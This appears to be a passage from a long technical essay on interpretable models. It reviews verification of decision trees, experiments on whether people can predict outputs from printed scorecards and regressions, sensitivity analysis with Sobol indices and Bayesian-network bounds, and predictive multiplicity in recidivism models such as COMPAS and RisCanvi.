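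That suggestion is close to a contrastive explanation, and producing one requires the actual numbers. "Equal weighting" describes the weights but leaves out the scales and the cutoff, so nobody could work out from it what would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this kind of explanation, and left the Vienna court to decide what would be sufficient. The ruling also did not settle whether a short scorecard is a "complex" formula. A card with three conditions may well be concise and intelligible, especially if the lender adds a line about what would have changed the result.

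A company that thinks the information includes trade secrets must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator could therefore run checks like those described here on a model that the public never reads.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone thought to state. The ten-step proof for CartPole is correct but does not cover the eleventh step. Bastani and colleagues also had a CartPole tree that earned a perfect score for keeping the pole from falling but was not stable, meaning that it did not reliably bring the pole to rest. Someone also has to write the property in formal logic, which people often misread.

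The asthma case shows that this objection holds only in part. Before the rule turned up, nobody on the pneumonia project would have thought to ask a computer about asthma. But they could have stated a more general property, that no serious illness should lower a patient's predicted risk. Checking every weight in the logistic regression against that property would have caught the asthma weight, and also the chest pain weight if it was negative, as seems likely. It would have missed a weight that had the right sign but was much too small. So checking a general property can reveal faults that readers overlook, but people still have to know enough to state the property, and reading the model is one way to get ideas for it.

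A proof also depends on a description of the world. Toy Pong has no friction and the ball bounces perfectly. For the Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no description of how the ball and paddles move, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. A search of a credit model may turn up an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. Siala and colleagues add background facts to prevent this, for example that only adults have salaries, but they note that users may leave some out.

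Even a genuine counterexample may be rare. The search for an applicant who is refused after a raise returns the same result whether the fault affects half of all applicants or one in a million. Finding out how much the fault matters requires data on real applicants or a variance-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the spread of the outputs.

The amount of computation is a serious problem for models that run in a loop. CartPole has only four inputs, and the trees that König and colleagues tried to improve had at most 128 leaves. Yet 40 of their 48 runs ran out of memory, because every step can cut each piece into several more. The problem is worse when several agents act together. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) notes that the number of joint situations is the number for one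 agent raised to the power of the number of agents. Five drones with 1,000 situations each have 10^15 joint situations, no matter how short each drone's tree is.

A lender's scorecard or a hospital's decision tree usually makes one decision at a time, so this growth doesn't occur. If the model is short enough to print on a card, a computer can check every case in seconds, so computing time is a poor reason to skip the check.

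## Can people predict a model's output from its printed form?

A computer can check every case of a short scorecard, but the applicant, the clerk and the judge usually have only the printout. A model is simulatable if people can work out from the printout what it will do. This is easy to measure. Researchers give people a model and an input, ask for the output, and count the right answers. They have tested several thousand people this way. Some also set harder tasks, such as finding a change that would reverse a decision, spotting a bad prediction or approving a whole set of rules.

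### Working out a single answer

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people online to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a hidden layer of three units. They analyzed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had really tried. The inputs had names like a and b, so knowing the subject couldn't help. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

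People received the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets. On the worksheets, they multiplied each input by its coefficient, added up the products and used Google's search bar as a calculator for the last step. They then answered a "what if" question, in which one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. The change reversed the answer half the time.

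| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people can interpret trees and logistic regressions in this sense but not neural networks, since the 54 percent accuracy for networks on the "what if" question could be chance. That conclusion is too favorable to logistic regression. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, and nobody else made a mistake, then about 54 percent of people worked out the answer for the tree, 27 percent for the regression and 20 percent for the network. On a worksheet the regression is just a shorter sum than the network, and the difference between their results on the first question was not statistically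 significant.

Trees probably do better because comparing a number with a threshold takes little precision. Someone following the heart-attack tree only has to see that an age of 40 is below 62.5, and would take the same branch for a patient aged 20. In a weighted sum, every number affects the total, so an early arithmetic mistake carries through to the result.

Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations that each answer required. Each question in a tree takes about three: fetching the input, checking whether the branch has ended, and making the comparison. In their example, one input takes 17 operations and another input to the same tree takes 32. People took longer as the count rose for all three kinds of model. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees, perhaps because the counts for the other two kinds covered a narrower range. People consistently failed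 on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Changing a threshold can send an input down a longer path, so how hard a tree is to follow depends partly on its parameters.

A much larger set of experiments tested whether people could predict a model's output when the numbers were in dollars. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model had two inputs:

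price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's predicted price for a one-bathroom, 750-square-foot apartment is $840,000. A second version kept the same two coefficients and constant but added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

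In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. Except for one group that worked without a model, they guessed the model's price for each new apartment before seeing it. People who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new people gave the same result.

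Readers of the eight-input formula could have ignored six of the coefficients and still got the right rounded price for each of the ten ordinary apartments in the test. They couldn't easily have known this, because the coefficients are in different units. One is per dollar of maintenance fee and another is per mile to the subway, so their sizes don't show which input affects the price more.

The format people find easiest can also vary with the data. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Each person got a small decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two to help them. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could rely on knowing about poisonous mushrooms. Sometimes people could see this aid while predicting, and sometimes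 they had to remember it.

With the tree in view, people predicted correctly 79 percent of the time on mushrooms and 75 percent on wine. From memory, they scored 64 percent on both. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. They scored lower than the tree group on mushrooms with the explanation in view (66 percent), but higher on wine from memory (72 percent). These scores overstate how well the general public would do, because they exclude another 300 people who failed a comprehension test. The trees and weights agreed with the network in only 90 percent of cases, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have scored 90 percent.

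### Direction and size

Dervovic and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan Chase, separately, on whether a model's output would go up or down and on how much it would change. They compared logistic regression with their straight-line version, in which a coefficient adds the same amount to nearly everyone's risk.

Each participant worked through six scenarios. Each scenario gave a constant, two coefficients, two input values and the resulting output, then changed one input. Participants said whether the output would rise or fall. They also chose the size of the change from about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or answered "don't know".

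Participants did nearly as well on direction with the logistic model as with the straight-line one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap was 3 to 16 percentage points. The gap was larger on size, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. Most answers about the straight-line model were correct. For the logistic model, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers and then correct ones. Yet when asked which model was easiest to use, most participants said neither, and only one chose the logistic model.

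Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of model they were seeing. With the straight-line model, participants only had to multiply the coefficient by the change in the input. With the logistic model, they had the parameters but first had to work out part of the structure, the S-shaped output curve, from three practice scenarios. Specialists who knew it was a logistic regression and had a calculator would surely have done better, but an applicant who receives a bare list of weights from a lender is in the same position as these participants.

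Direction was also the easy part in the survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues, in which 92 to 100 percent of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. Before their main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud, and some deliberately ignored the sizes of the weights. These students checked each weight's sign, glanced at a bar showing how high the input was, and judged the balance by eye. One relied mainly on remembering that the weight for a mushroom's width was negative and the weight for its height was positive. Other students did rough arithmetic with the weights, and one found the sums too hard whenever the total was close to zero. With trees, students had to remember exact thresholds, and one compared an input with 0.56 instead of the correct 0.72.

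Judging by eye is sometimes more accurate than approximate arithmetic. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared strategies using a computer simulation of their participants. On wine, the simulated participants who judged by eye were right 73 percent of the time, against 48 percent for those who did approximate arithmetic. On mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 63 percent against 53. Nobody has checked these simulated results by assigning strategies to real people.

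People can learn how much each input adds to a model's output when the arithmetic is simple enough. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price each new apartment before they saw the model's price for it. Those who had seen the two-input formula for earlier apartments came closer to the model's prices than the other groups did. They had apparently learned that a bathroom was worth $350,000 and a square foot $1,000. Both numbers are round, in dollars, and the same for every apartment. The straight-line model at JPMorgan was easy for the same reasons.

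People are good at telling from a printed model whether an input raises or lowers the output, but they judge by how much well only when a number in the model has the same effect in every case. Direction and rough size may be enough to rank applicants, but a borrower who wants to know whether paying down a credit card will bring their predicted risk below a cutoff needs a more exact figure.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

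In their "what if" question, Slack and colleagues told people which input had changed. A rejected applicant has the harder task of finding a change that would reverse the decision. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also tested this task, by asking people to change one input as little as possible so that the neural network's prediction would flip.

People did worse at this than at predicting outputs. On wine, they succeeded 44 percent of the time with weights and 27 percent with a tree. On mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly. The wine result seems odd because a tree shows its thresholds directly. A reader can see, for example, that alcohol must fall below 11 and change it to 10.9.

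Most of the trouble came from the tree, which was a simplified copy of the neural network. It agreed with the network 90 percent of the time, but its thresholds were not necessarily where the network's verdict changed. People with a tree made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they aimed for the printed number. Moving a wine just past the tree's threshold could leave the network's verdict unchanged. In the simulation, people who went further past the threshold succeeded more often.

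The 27 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well people can use a tree that makes the decisions itself. It supports Rudin's complaint about explaining one model with another, because a copy can match nine in ten of the original model's decisions and still be a bad guide for someone who wants to change the decision they received.

### Noticing a bad prediction

Rudin argues that readable models are safer because people can spot their errors. If so, people who see the coefficients should catch more bad predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with the last two apartments in their first experiment, which both had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

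The first apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-input formula valued it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for about $649,000. The second was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula valued it at $1,516,000, but would have valued it at $816,000 with one bathroom.

People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box, so their estimates were worse. The second experiment gave the same result. The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment in how far they moved from the model's price for the less strange two-bathroom apartment. People without a model gave better estimates for that apartment than people with one, although a model helped on ordinary apartments.

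The formula looks reasonable. More bathrooms do go with higher prices, so the sign is right, and $350,000 is a plausible amount in a neighborhood where larger apartments sell for millions. To see the fault, a reader has to imagine a small apartment with three bathrooms and notice that the formula has no term for bedrooms that would lower the price. The researchers chose the two apartments this way, after looking at the large coefficient on bathrooms, and they point out that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The printed coefficient helped people who were looking for a fault, but it seems to have hindered people who were pricing apartments.

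One likely explanation is that people looking at coefficients were overloaded and paid less attention to the apartment. The other is anchoring, since people with the simple formula could calculate the model's high price themselves and may have stuck close to it after writing it down. People with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

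The harm did not appear in the third experiment, which had 1,000 participants. They priced all twelve apartments before hearing about a model, then saw the model's price next to their own estimate and could revise their estimate. Those who saw the coefficients corrected the two bad predictions about as well as everyone else. This fits both explanations, because people had already looked at each apartment without distraction and their anchor was now their own estimate.

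The fourth experiment separated the two. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's price, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red message that said the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. The unusual apartments were the one with three bathrooms and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gave $1.14 million.

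Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and showing the coefficients made no significant difference. So anchoring on their own calculations can't be the whole explanation, and overload probably caused much of the harm. A lender could add similar warnings, but someone would have to decide which applications count as unusual or train a second model to find them. Asking staff for their own estimate first is simpler, and the third experiment suggests it might help.

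The participants were members of the public paid between $1 and $2.50, and a real-estate broker would probably have questioned the third bathroom. The experiments also used only one linear model. They are still evidence against the idea that showing people the model's numbers is enough to make them notice errors.

There is some contrary evidence. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour. Participants could get help from an additive model with six inputs, such as temperature and time of day. About half of them first saw graphs of the model's six curves.

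People who saw the graphs had an average error of 108.8 bikes, compared with 115.9 for those who didn't. Bohlen and colleagues also split the participants into three groups by how freely they could adjust the model's predictions, and those who saw the graphs did better in all three.

| Changes allowed to the model's prediction | Average error, graphs shown | Average error, graphs hidden |
|---|---|---|
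| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect this small would take about 1,300 people. If the effect is real, it may have little to do with checking the model. People in the first two groups who declined to use the model never saw its predictions, and the graphs may simply have taught them how weather and time of day affect bike rentals. The test also did not include deliberate traps like the three-bathroom apartment. A visible model could well improve people's judgment on ordinary cases and still make them slower to notice a strange one.

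### Approving a set of rules

A regulator or safety engineer has to decide whether a model is acceptable in every case that might arise. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something close to this in *STL*, using rules for robots written in signal temporal logic, a notation for limits on how quantities may change over time. Under one rule, quoted from earlier work, if a certain height stays below 1.69 from time step 470 to 491, then a certain speed must be at least 3.31 from step 473 to 490, or else another condition applies. Many engineers call such rules interpretable because each number has a meaning and the whole rule fits on a line or two. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

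In one test, 62 participants judged sets of rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each set, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game for the blue team, some plan that obeyed them would let blue lose, or no plan could obey them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer.

The average score was 45 percent. Random guessing would have scored 33 percent, but the rules guaranteed a win in half the cases, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

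Participants leaned toward approving. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a rule is worse for safety than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets dangerous rules through.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notations, scored somewhat higher (correlation 0.28). The 13 who knew the field were very confident, and equally confident in their wrong and right answers. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rules as a tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

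The 45 percent isn't comparable with Slack and colleagues' 77 percent for trees, because Siu and colleagues asked a much harder question. Following one input through a tree takes a few comparisons, but approving a set of rules means ruling out every bad plan. Siu and colleagues also did not separate mistakes about numbers from mistakes about logic. Their participants had to do by eye the kind of search that Bastani and colleagues gave to a solver, which found the losing game in Pong.

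### An experiment on the numbers alone

None of these studies shows how much the difficulty of prediction depends on the parameters, because none kept a model's structure fixed and changed only its numbers. Slack and colleagues varied the type of model and the number of inputs. Dervovic and colleagues came closer by using different coefficients in the same two formulas across six scenarios, but they also changed the inputs and pooled the results. In their second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the apartment prices and nearly all the coefficients by ten to match typical American prices. This amounts to a change of units, and people behaved much as before.

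Researchers could use the credit scorecard to test whether the threshold affects how accurately people predict its output. They could randomly give some people a version that flags applicants at 3 points and others a version that flags them at 8, with everything else on the card the same. Everyone would judge the same eight kinds of applicant and do the same additions, so any difference in accuracy between the groups would have to come from the threshold.

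The two versions give different verdicts on four of the eight kinds, those with totals of 3, 4, 5 and 6. People who ignored the threshold would give the same answers whichever version they had, so they would average 50 percent on these four across the two groups, while people who used it correctly would score 100 percent. A third group could get the card with the threshold blanked out, to show what readers assume from the structure alone.

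The researchers could then ask whether an applicant's age can ever change the decision. It can when the threshold is 6, but not when it is 3 or 8. Readers have to compare combinations of conditions instead of adding up one applicant's points, and the results of Siu and colleagues suggest that many would get it wrong. Some would probably answer yes for all three thresholds because age is on the card.

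A similar test would work for logistic regression, using versions of the default-risk formula that differ only in the constant. If people shown different constants gave the same estimate of how much a rise in utilization adds to the risk, they would be reading the coefficient and ignoring the constant.

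## How far do outputs move when the numbers move?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's outputs change when researchers vary its parameters or inputs. A computer can do this without any readers, for example by running the credit scorecard with the threshold at 3 and again at 8, and counting the applicants whose verdicts differ.

### Changing one number at a time

The method that needs the least computation is to change one parameter, keep the others fixed, and measure how the output changes. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status* applies this method to a model of COVID-19 in South Korea and ranks the 15 parameters that most affect the number of infections over four months. Testing 15 parameters at a low and a high value takes 31 runs, including the baseline, while testing every combination of low, middle and high values would take more than 14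 million.

Changing one parameter at a time can miss the effects of parameters that interact. Suppose y = a × b, and a and b both start at zero. Changing either one alone leaves y at zero, so neither appears to matter, but raising both to 10 raises y to 100.

The same thing can happen on the credit scorecard, with its points of 5, 3 and 1 and its threshold of 6. Raising short employment to 4 points or low age to 2 changes no verdicts alone. With both changes, however, applicants with short employment and low age reach 6, and the lender flags them even if they have hardly used their cards.

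### Sobol indices

A more thorough method varies all the parameters at once. The researcher gives each one a range of plausible values, runs the model on many random combinations, and works out how much each parameter contributes to the spread of the outputs. The usual measures are Sobol indices. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes them as the recommended practice.

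The first-order index of a parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output, E is the average and Var is the variance. To calculate it, fix Xᵢ at some value, average the output over all the other parameters, and see how much that average varies as Xᵢ changes. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ.

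Homma and Saltelli later proposed the total index, according to *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025). It also counts the effects that Xᵢ has in combination with other parameters:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every parameter except Xᵢ.

In the earlier example, y = a × b, suppose a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If a is fixed, the average of y is a times the average of b, which is 0 for every value of a, so the first-order index of a is 0. The total index of a comes from fixing b instead. The variance of y is then b², which averages 1. The overall variance of y is E[a²] × E[b²], which is also 1, so the total index of a is 1/1 = 1. The same is true of b, so the two total indices add up to 2. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because an interaction counts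 toward every parameter involved in it, as *Modeling late-time sensitivity to initial conditions in Boussinesq Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2025) points out.

The indices depend on the assumed ranges as well as on the formula. If a and b have a mean of 2 instead of 0, each has a first-order index of 0.44 and a total index of 0.56. A report that a parameter explains 44 percent of the variance therefore means little unless it also gives the assumed ranges.

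Sobol indices can also be computed for inputs. The table below gives them for the credit scorecard, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. It assumes that the three conditions are independent and that each applies to half of all applicants.

| Condition | Points | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Short employment | 3 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Low age | 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

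Short employment is worth three times as many points as low age but has the same indices, because either one is enough to flag an applicant with high utilization. At a threshold of 8, low age would have a total index of zero because age never changes a verdict. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that an input with a total index near zero can be set to any value in its range without much effect. At that threshold, the lender could therefore stop asking for applicants' ages.

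### A limit that needs no simulation

In a Bayesian network, a theorem limits in advance how much changing a probability can change the output. The network consists of a diagram of which things influence which, which is its structure, and tables of probabilities, which are its parameters. People use it to answer queries, such as how likely a disease is given certain symptoms.

Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit for parameters that belong to a yes-or-no variable. If someone changes such a parameter from θ to θ′, and the answer to a query moves from p to p′ as a result, then

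|ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))| ≤ |ln(θ′/(1 − θ′)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))|

The query's log-odds can't move by more than the parameter's log-odds do, so a change that multiplies the parameter's odds by 3 can at most multiply or divide the query's odds by 3. Chan and Darwiche proved this by first showing that, whatever the diagram looks like, the query's probability p changes at a rate of at most p(1 − p)/(θ(1 − θ)) as the parameter θ changes. Integrating this bound over the whole change gives the limit on the log-odds.

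The table shows how far various changes can raise a query that starts at 0.5.

| Change in the parameter | Size of the change | Odds multiplied by | Highest possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 to 0.036 | 0.016 | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 10.1 | 0.91 |

The smallest change in the table can have the largest effect because it is close to 1. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the chance that the event doesn't happen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

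In Chan and Darwiche's fire alarm example, someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the alarm. Suppose an expert thinks this probability should be at least 0.65. Chan and Darwiche's software, SamIam, found two single-parameter changes that would achieve this. One raises the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036, and the other lowers the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. Changing any one of the probabilities for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would not be enough.

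Rounding is therefore riskier here than it was in MYCIN, where coarser certainty factors mostly led to the same treatments. Rounding the fire network's probabilities to the nearest tenth would change the prior probability of alarm tampering from 0.02 to 0, and no evidence could then raise it.

The actual effect of a change is often smaller than the limit. Raising the tampering probability to 0.036 also changes the probability of a fire, from 0.029 to 0.021. The theorem limits the new value only to between 0.016 and 0.053. But Chan and Darwiche construct a network that reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter limit holds for every network. The limits for separate changes also combine. Ten parameters whose odds are each wrong by a factor of 1.5 could together move a query from 0.5 to 0.98 in the worst case.

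### Models with many parameters

CovidSim, an epidemic simulation developed at Imperial College London, helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. It isn't a readable model, but with 940 parameters it is a good test of how many of a large model's numbers matter. Researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity analysis of it in 2021.

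With advice from the Imperial team, they set aside parameters that seemed irrelevant, such as those for vaccination, and varied 60 of the rest in early tests. The final analysis varied the 19 that seemed to matter most, with 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Three parameters explained about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people began to isolate, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The last mattered only early on. The first-order indices of all 19 added up to a little under 0.8 in one scenario and about 0.9 in the other, so interactions between parameters accounted for a fairly small share of the variance.

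Even with so few important parameters, the outputs were very uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs, but was 0.61 for predicted deaths in the scenario with stricter controls and 0.39 in the other scenario. CovidSim therefore about tripled the uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. In the stricter scenario, the average prediction was almost double the 8,700 deaths Imperial originally forecast, and a toll five or six times as high was possible, though unlikely.

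Expert judgment ruled out most of the 940 parameters before anyone varied them, so the analysis may have missed an important one. It also failed to explain CovidSim's errors, because the range of predictions matched the actual death count poorly in both scenarios. The researchers concluded that uncertainty about the model's structure and the choice of scenario mattered as well as the parameters.

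Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined the effects of changing parameters in combination. A model is "sloppy" if most combinations of changes barely affect its output but a few affect it strongly. The credit scorecard shows why combinations matter. Doubling all the points and the threshold changes every number on the card but no verdicts, while doubling the threshold alone means that nobody is ever flagged.

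Gutenkunst and colleagues tested 17 models of biological processes such as metabolism and the body clock, each with between about ten and more than 200 parameters, and found that all 17 were sloppy. They measured sensitivity by the squared change in the outputs. In all but one model, it was over a million times greater for the most important combination of parameters than for the least important, so the parameters could move over a thousand times as far along the least important combination as along the most important one and have the same effect. The important combinations usually involved many parameters at once, so unlike CovidSim, these models had no short list of numbers to check.

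One of these models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Its 48 parameters were fitted together to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. This left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the model still made precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them. One of the predictions depended on 24 parameters. A researcher who measured those parameters separately would need to know all 24 to within about 25 percent to match the fitted model's precision. For about 18 of them, leaving just that one parameter uncertain by a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless.

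Like the flat maximum for weighted sums, sloppiness lets a model predict well but makes its individual numbers hard to interpret. A fitted constant may be far from its true value because the other constants compensate for it. If an expert corrects only that constant, the predictions may get worse. However, Gutenkunst and colleagues studied systems of differential equations, and a scorecard with three conditions has far less room for such compensation.

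### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Variance describes outputs as a group, but an applicant cares about a single output, and a small change in probability can reverse a decision. If a hospital treats everyone whose risk is at least 0.5, and a Bayesian network gives a patient a risk of 0.49, changing one of the network's parameters from 0.50 to 0.51 could be enough to get the patient treated.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposed two ways to count the people affected by the choice between similarly accurate models. Both compare a baseline model with all its competitors, which are models of the same type whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a small margin, such as one percentage point. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competitor. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of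 predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline.

Suppose a lender's data can't distinguish the credit scorecard from any card whose points each differ by at most one from the scorecard's 5, 3 and 1. With whole-number points and the threshold kept at 6, that makes 27 cards. All 27 give the same verdict for five of the eight kinds of applicant. The exceptions are people with only high utilization, people with high utilization and low age, and people with short employment and low age. If all eight kinds are equally common, ambiguity is therefore three out of eight, or 38 percent. Discrepancy is only 25 percent, because a single card can reverse at most two of the three verdicts, as the card with 6, 4 and 2 points does.

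In the worst case, everyone's prediction depends on the choice of model. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no inputs, with 25 people for each combination of inputs. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one "yes". A weighted sum with a cutoff can get at most 75 people right. Four rules achieve this, and each is wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and whichever rule is chosen, each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one of the others.

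When two models give a person different yes-or-no predictions, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. A competitor's error rate can exceed the baseline's by no more than the tolerance, so discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. With an error rate of 2 percent and a tolerance of 1 point, a competitor could change at most 5 percent of predictions.

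Models that predict reoffending are much less accurate than that. Marx and colleagues fitted weighted sums to eight American datasets and used an exact search to find competing models. The fitted models had error rates between 31 and 38 percent. On the COMPAS data for arrest for any crime, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

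They also print three of the COMPAS models, which use the same inputs with different weights. The baseline gives a weight of 0.5 to being 25 or younger. One competitor gives it 10.3, yet has the same error rate and agrees with the baseline about almost everyone. Another gives it 7.7 and disagrees with the baseline about 17 percent of people. So comparing the weights of two models is a poor way to guess how many people they treat differently.

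### A case with less disagreement

Singh and Castillo (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They used records of thousands of releases to build new scorecards with whole-number points, and kept 78 that were almost equally accurate. The points varied a lot from card to card, but in a test on 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 cards gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of them. Two cards picked at random agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time.

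That is far more agreement than accuracy alone would guarantee. Such scorecards are wrong about roughly 35 percent of people on these data. If 78 models each had that error rate and their errors overlapped as little as possible, two models picked at random would agree only 54 percent of the time. The Catalan scorecards mostly misclassified the same people.

Much of the large difference between these findings and those of Marx and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. All three measures can be calculated for the 27 versions of the credit scorecard.

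| Measure | 27 credit scorecards | COMPAS data | Catalan data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People about whom the models disagree at all | 38% | 44% | about 30% |
| Most predictions that one replacement model could change | 25% | 17% | not given |
| Chance that two random models agree about a random person | 86% | not given | 91% |

The same 78 scorecards have an agreement rate of 91 percent, which sounds high, and an ambiguity of 30 percent, which sounds alarming. The rest of the gap may be due to how the researchers chose their models. Singh and Castillo allowed only weights that pointed in the expected direction, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's predicted risk. They also favored models with similar error rates for different groups, and suggest that these restrictions may have reduced disagreement. Marx and colleagues restricted only the error rate. They also searched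 for every competing model, while Singh and Castillo used the 78 that their software found. Adding models cannot lower ambiguity, so a complete search in Catalonia would give at least 30 percent.

### Same accuracy, different people

Changing a model can leave its accuracy almost the same but change many people's predictions, because the new mistakes are offset by corrected ones. In the COMPAS data, the baseline and the competitor that differs from it most disagree about 168 people in every 1,000. The baseline is right for roughly 88 of them and the competitor for roughly 80. Replacing the baseline with the competitor would therefore change 168 predictions per 1,000 people but add only about 8 errors.

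Most of these people have scores near the threshold. Singh and Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated there, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same for predicted probabilities. The 27 credit scorecards show the same pattern. The applicants whose verdicts can change score 4, 5 or 6 on the original card, while the verdicts of those who score 3 or less, or 8 or more, can't change. An applicant who can see the points and the threshold can therefore roughly tell whether the exact numbers matter in their case.

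Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 73 percent for African Americans and 37 percent for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measured changes in the estimated risk of rearrest instead of yes-or-no predictions, and found an ambiguity of 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people.

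An organization that knows which people are affected can decide how to treat them. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, so that doubt favors the defendant. Compared with a single scorecard chosen for accuracy, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as reoffenders from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent.

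### Trees with slightly different thresholds

Decision trees have a threshold at every question, so the number of possible trees is enormous. Earlier programs that listed all the near-best trees allowed only a few thresholds for each input, sometimes just three. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced a program that can consider every threshold that would divide the training data differently. One credit dataset has 174,581 such thresholds.

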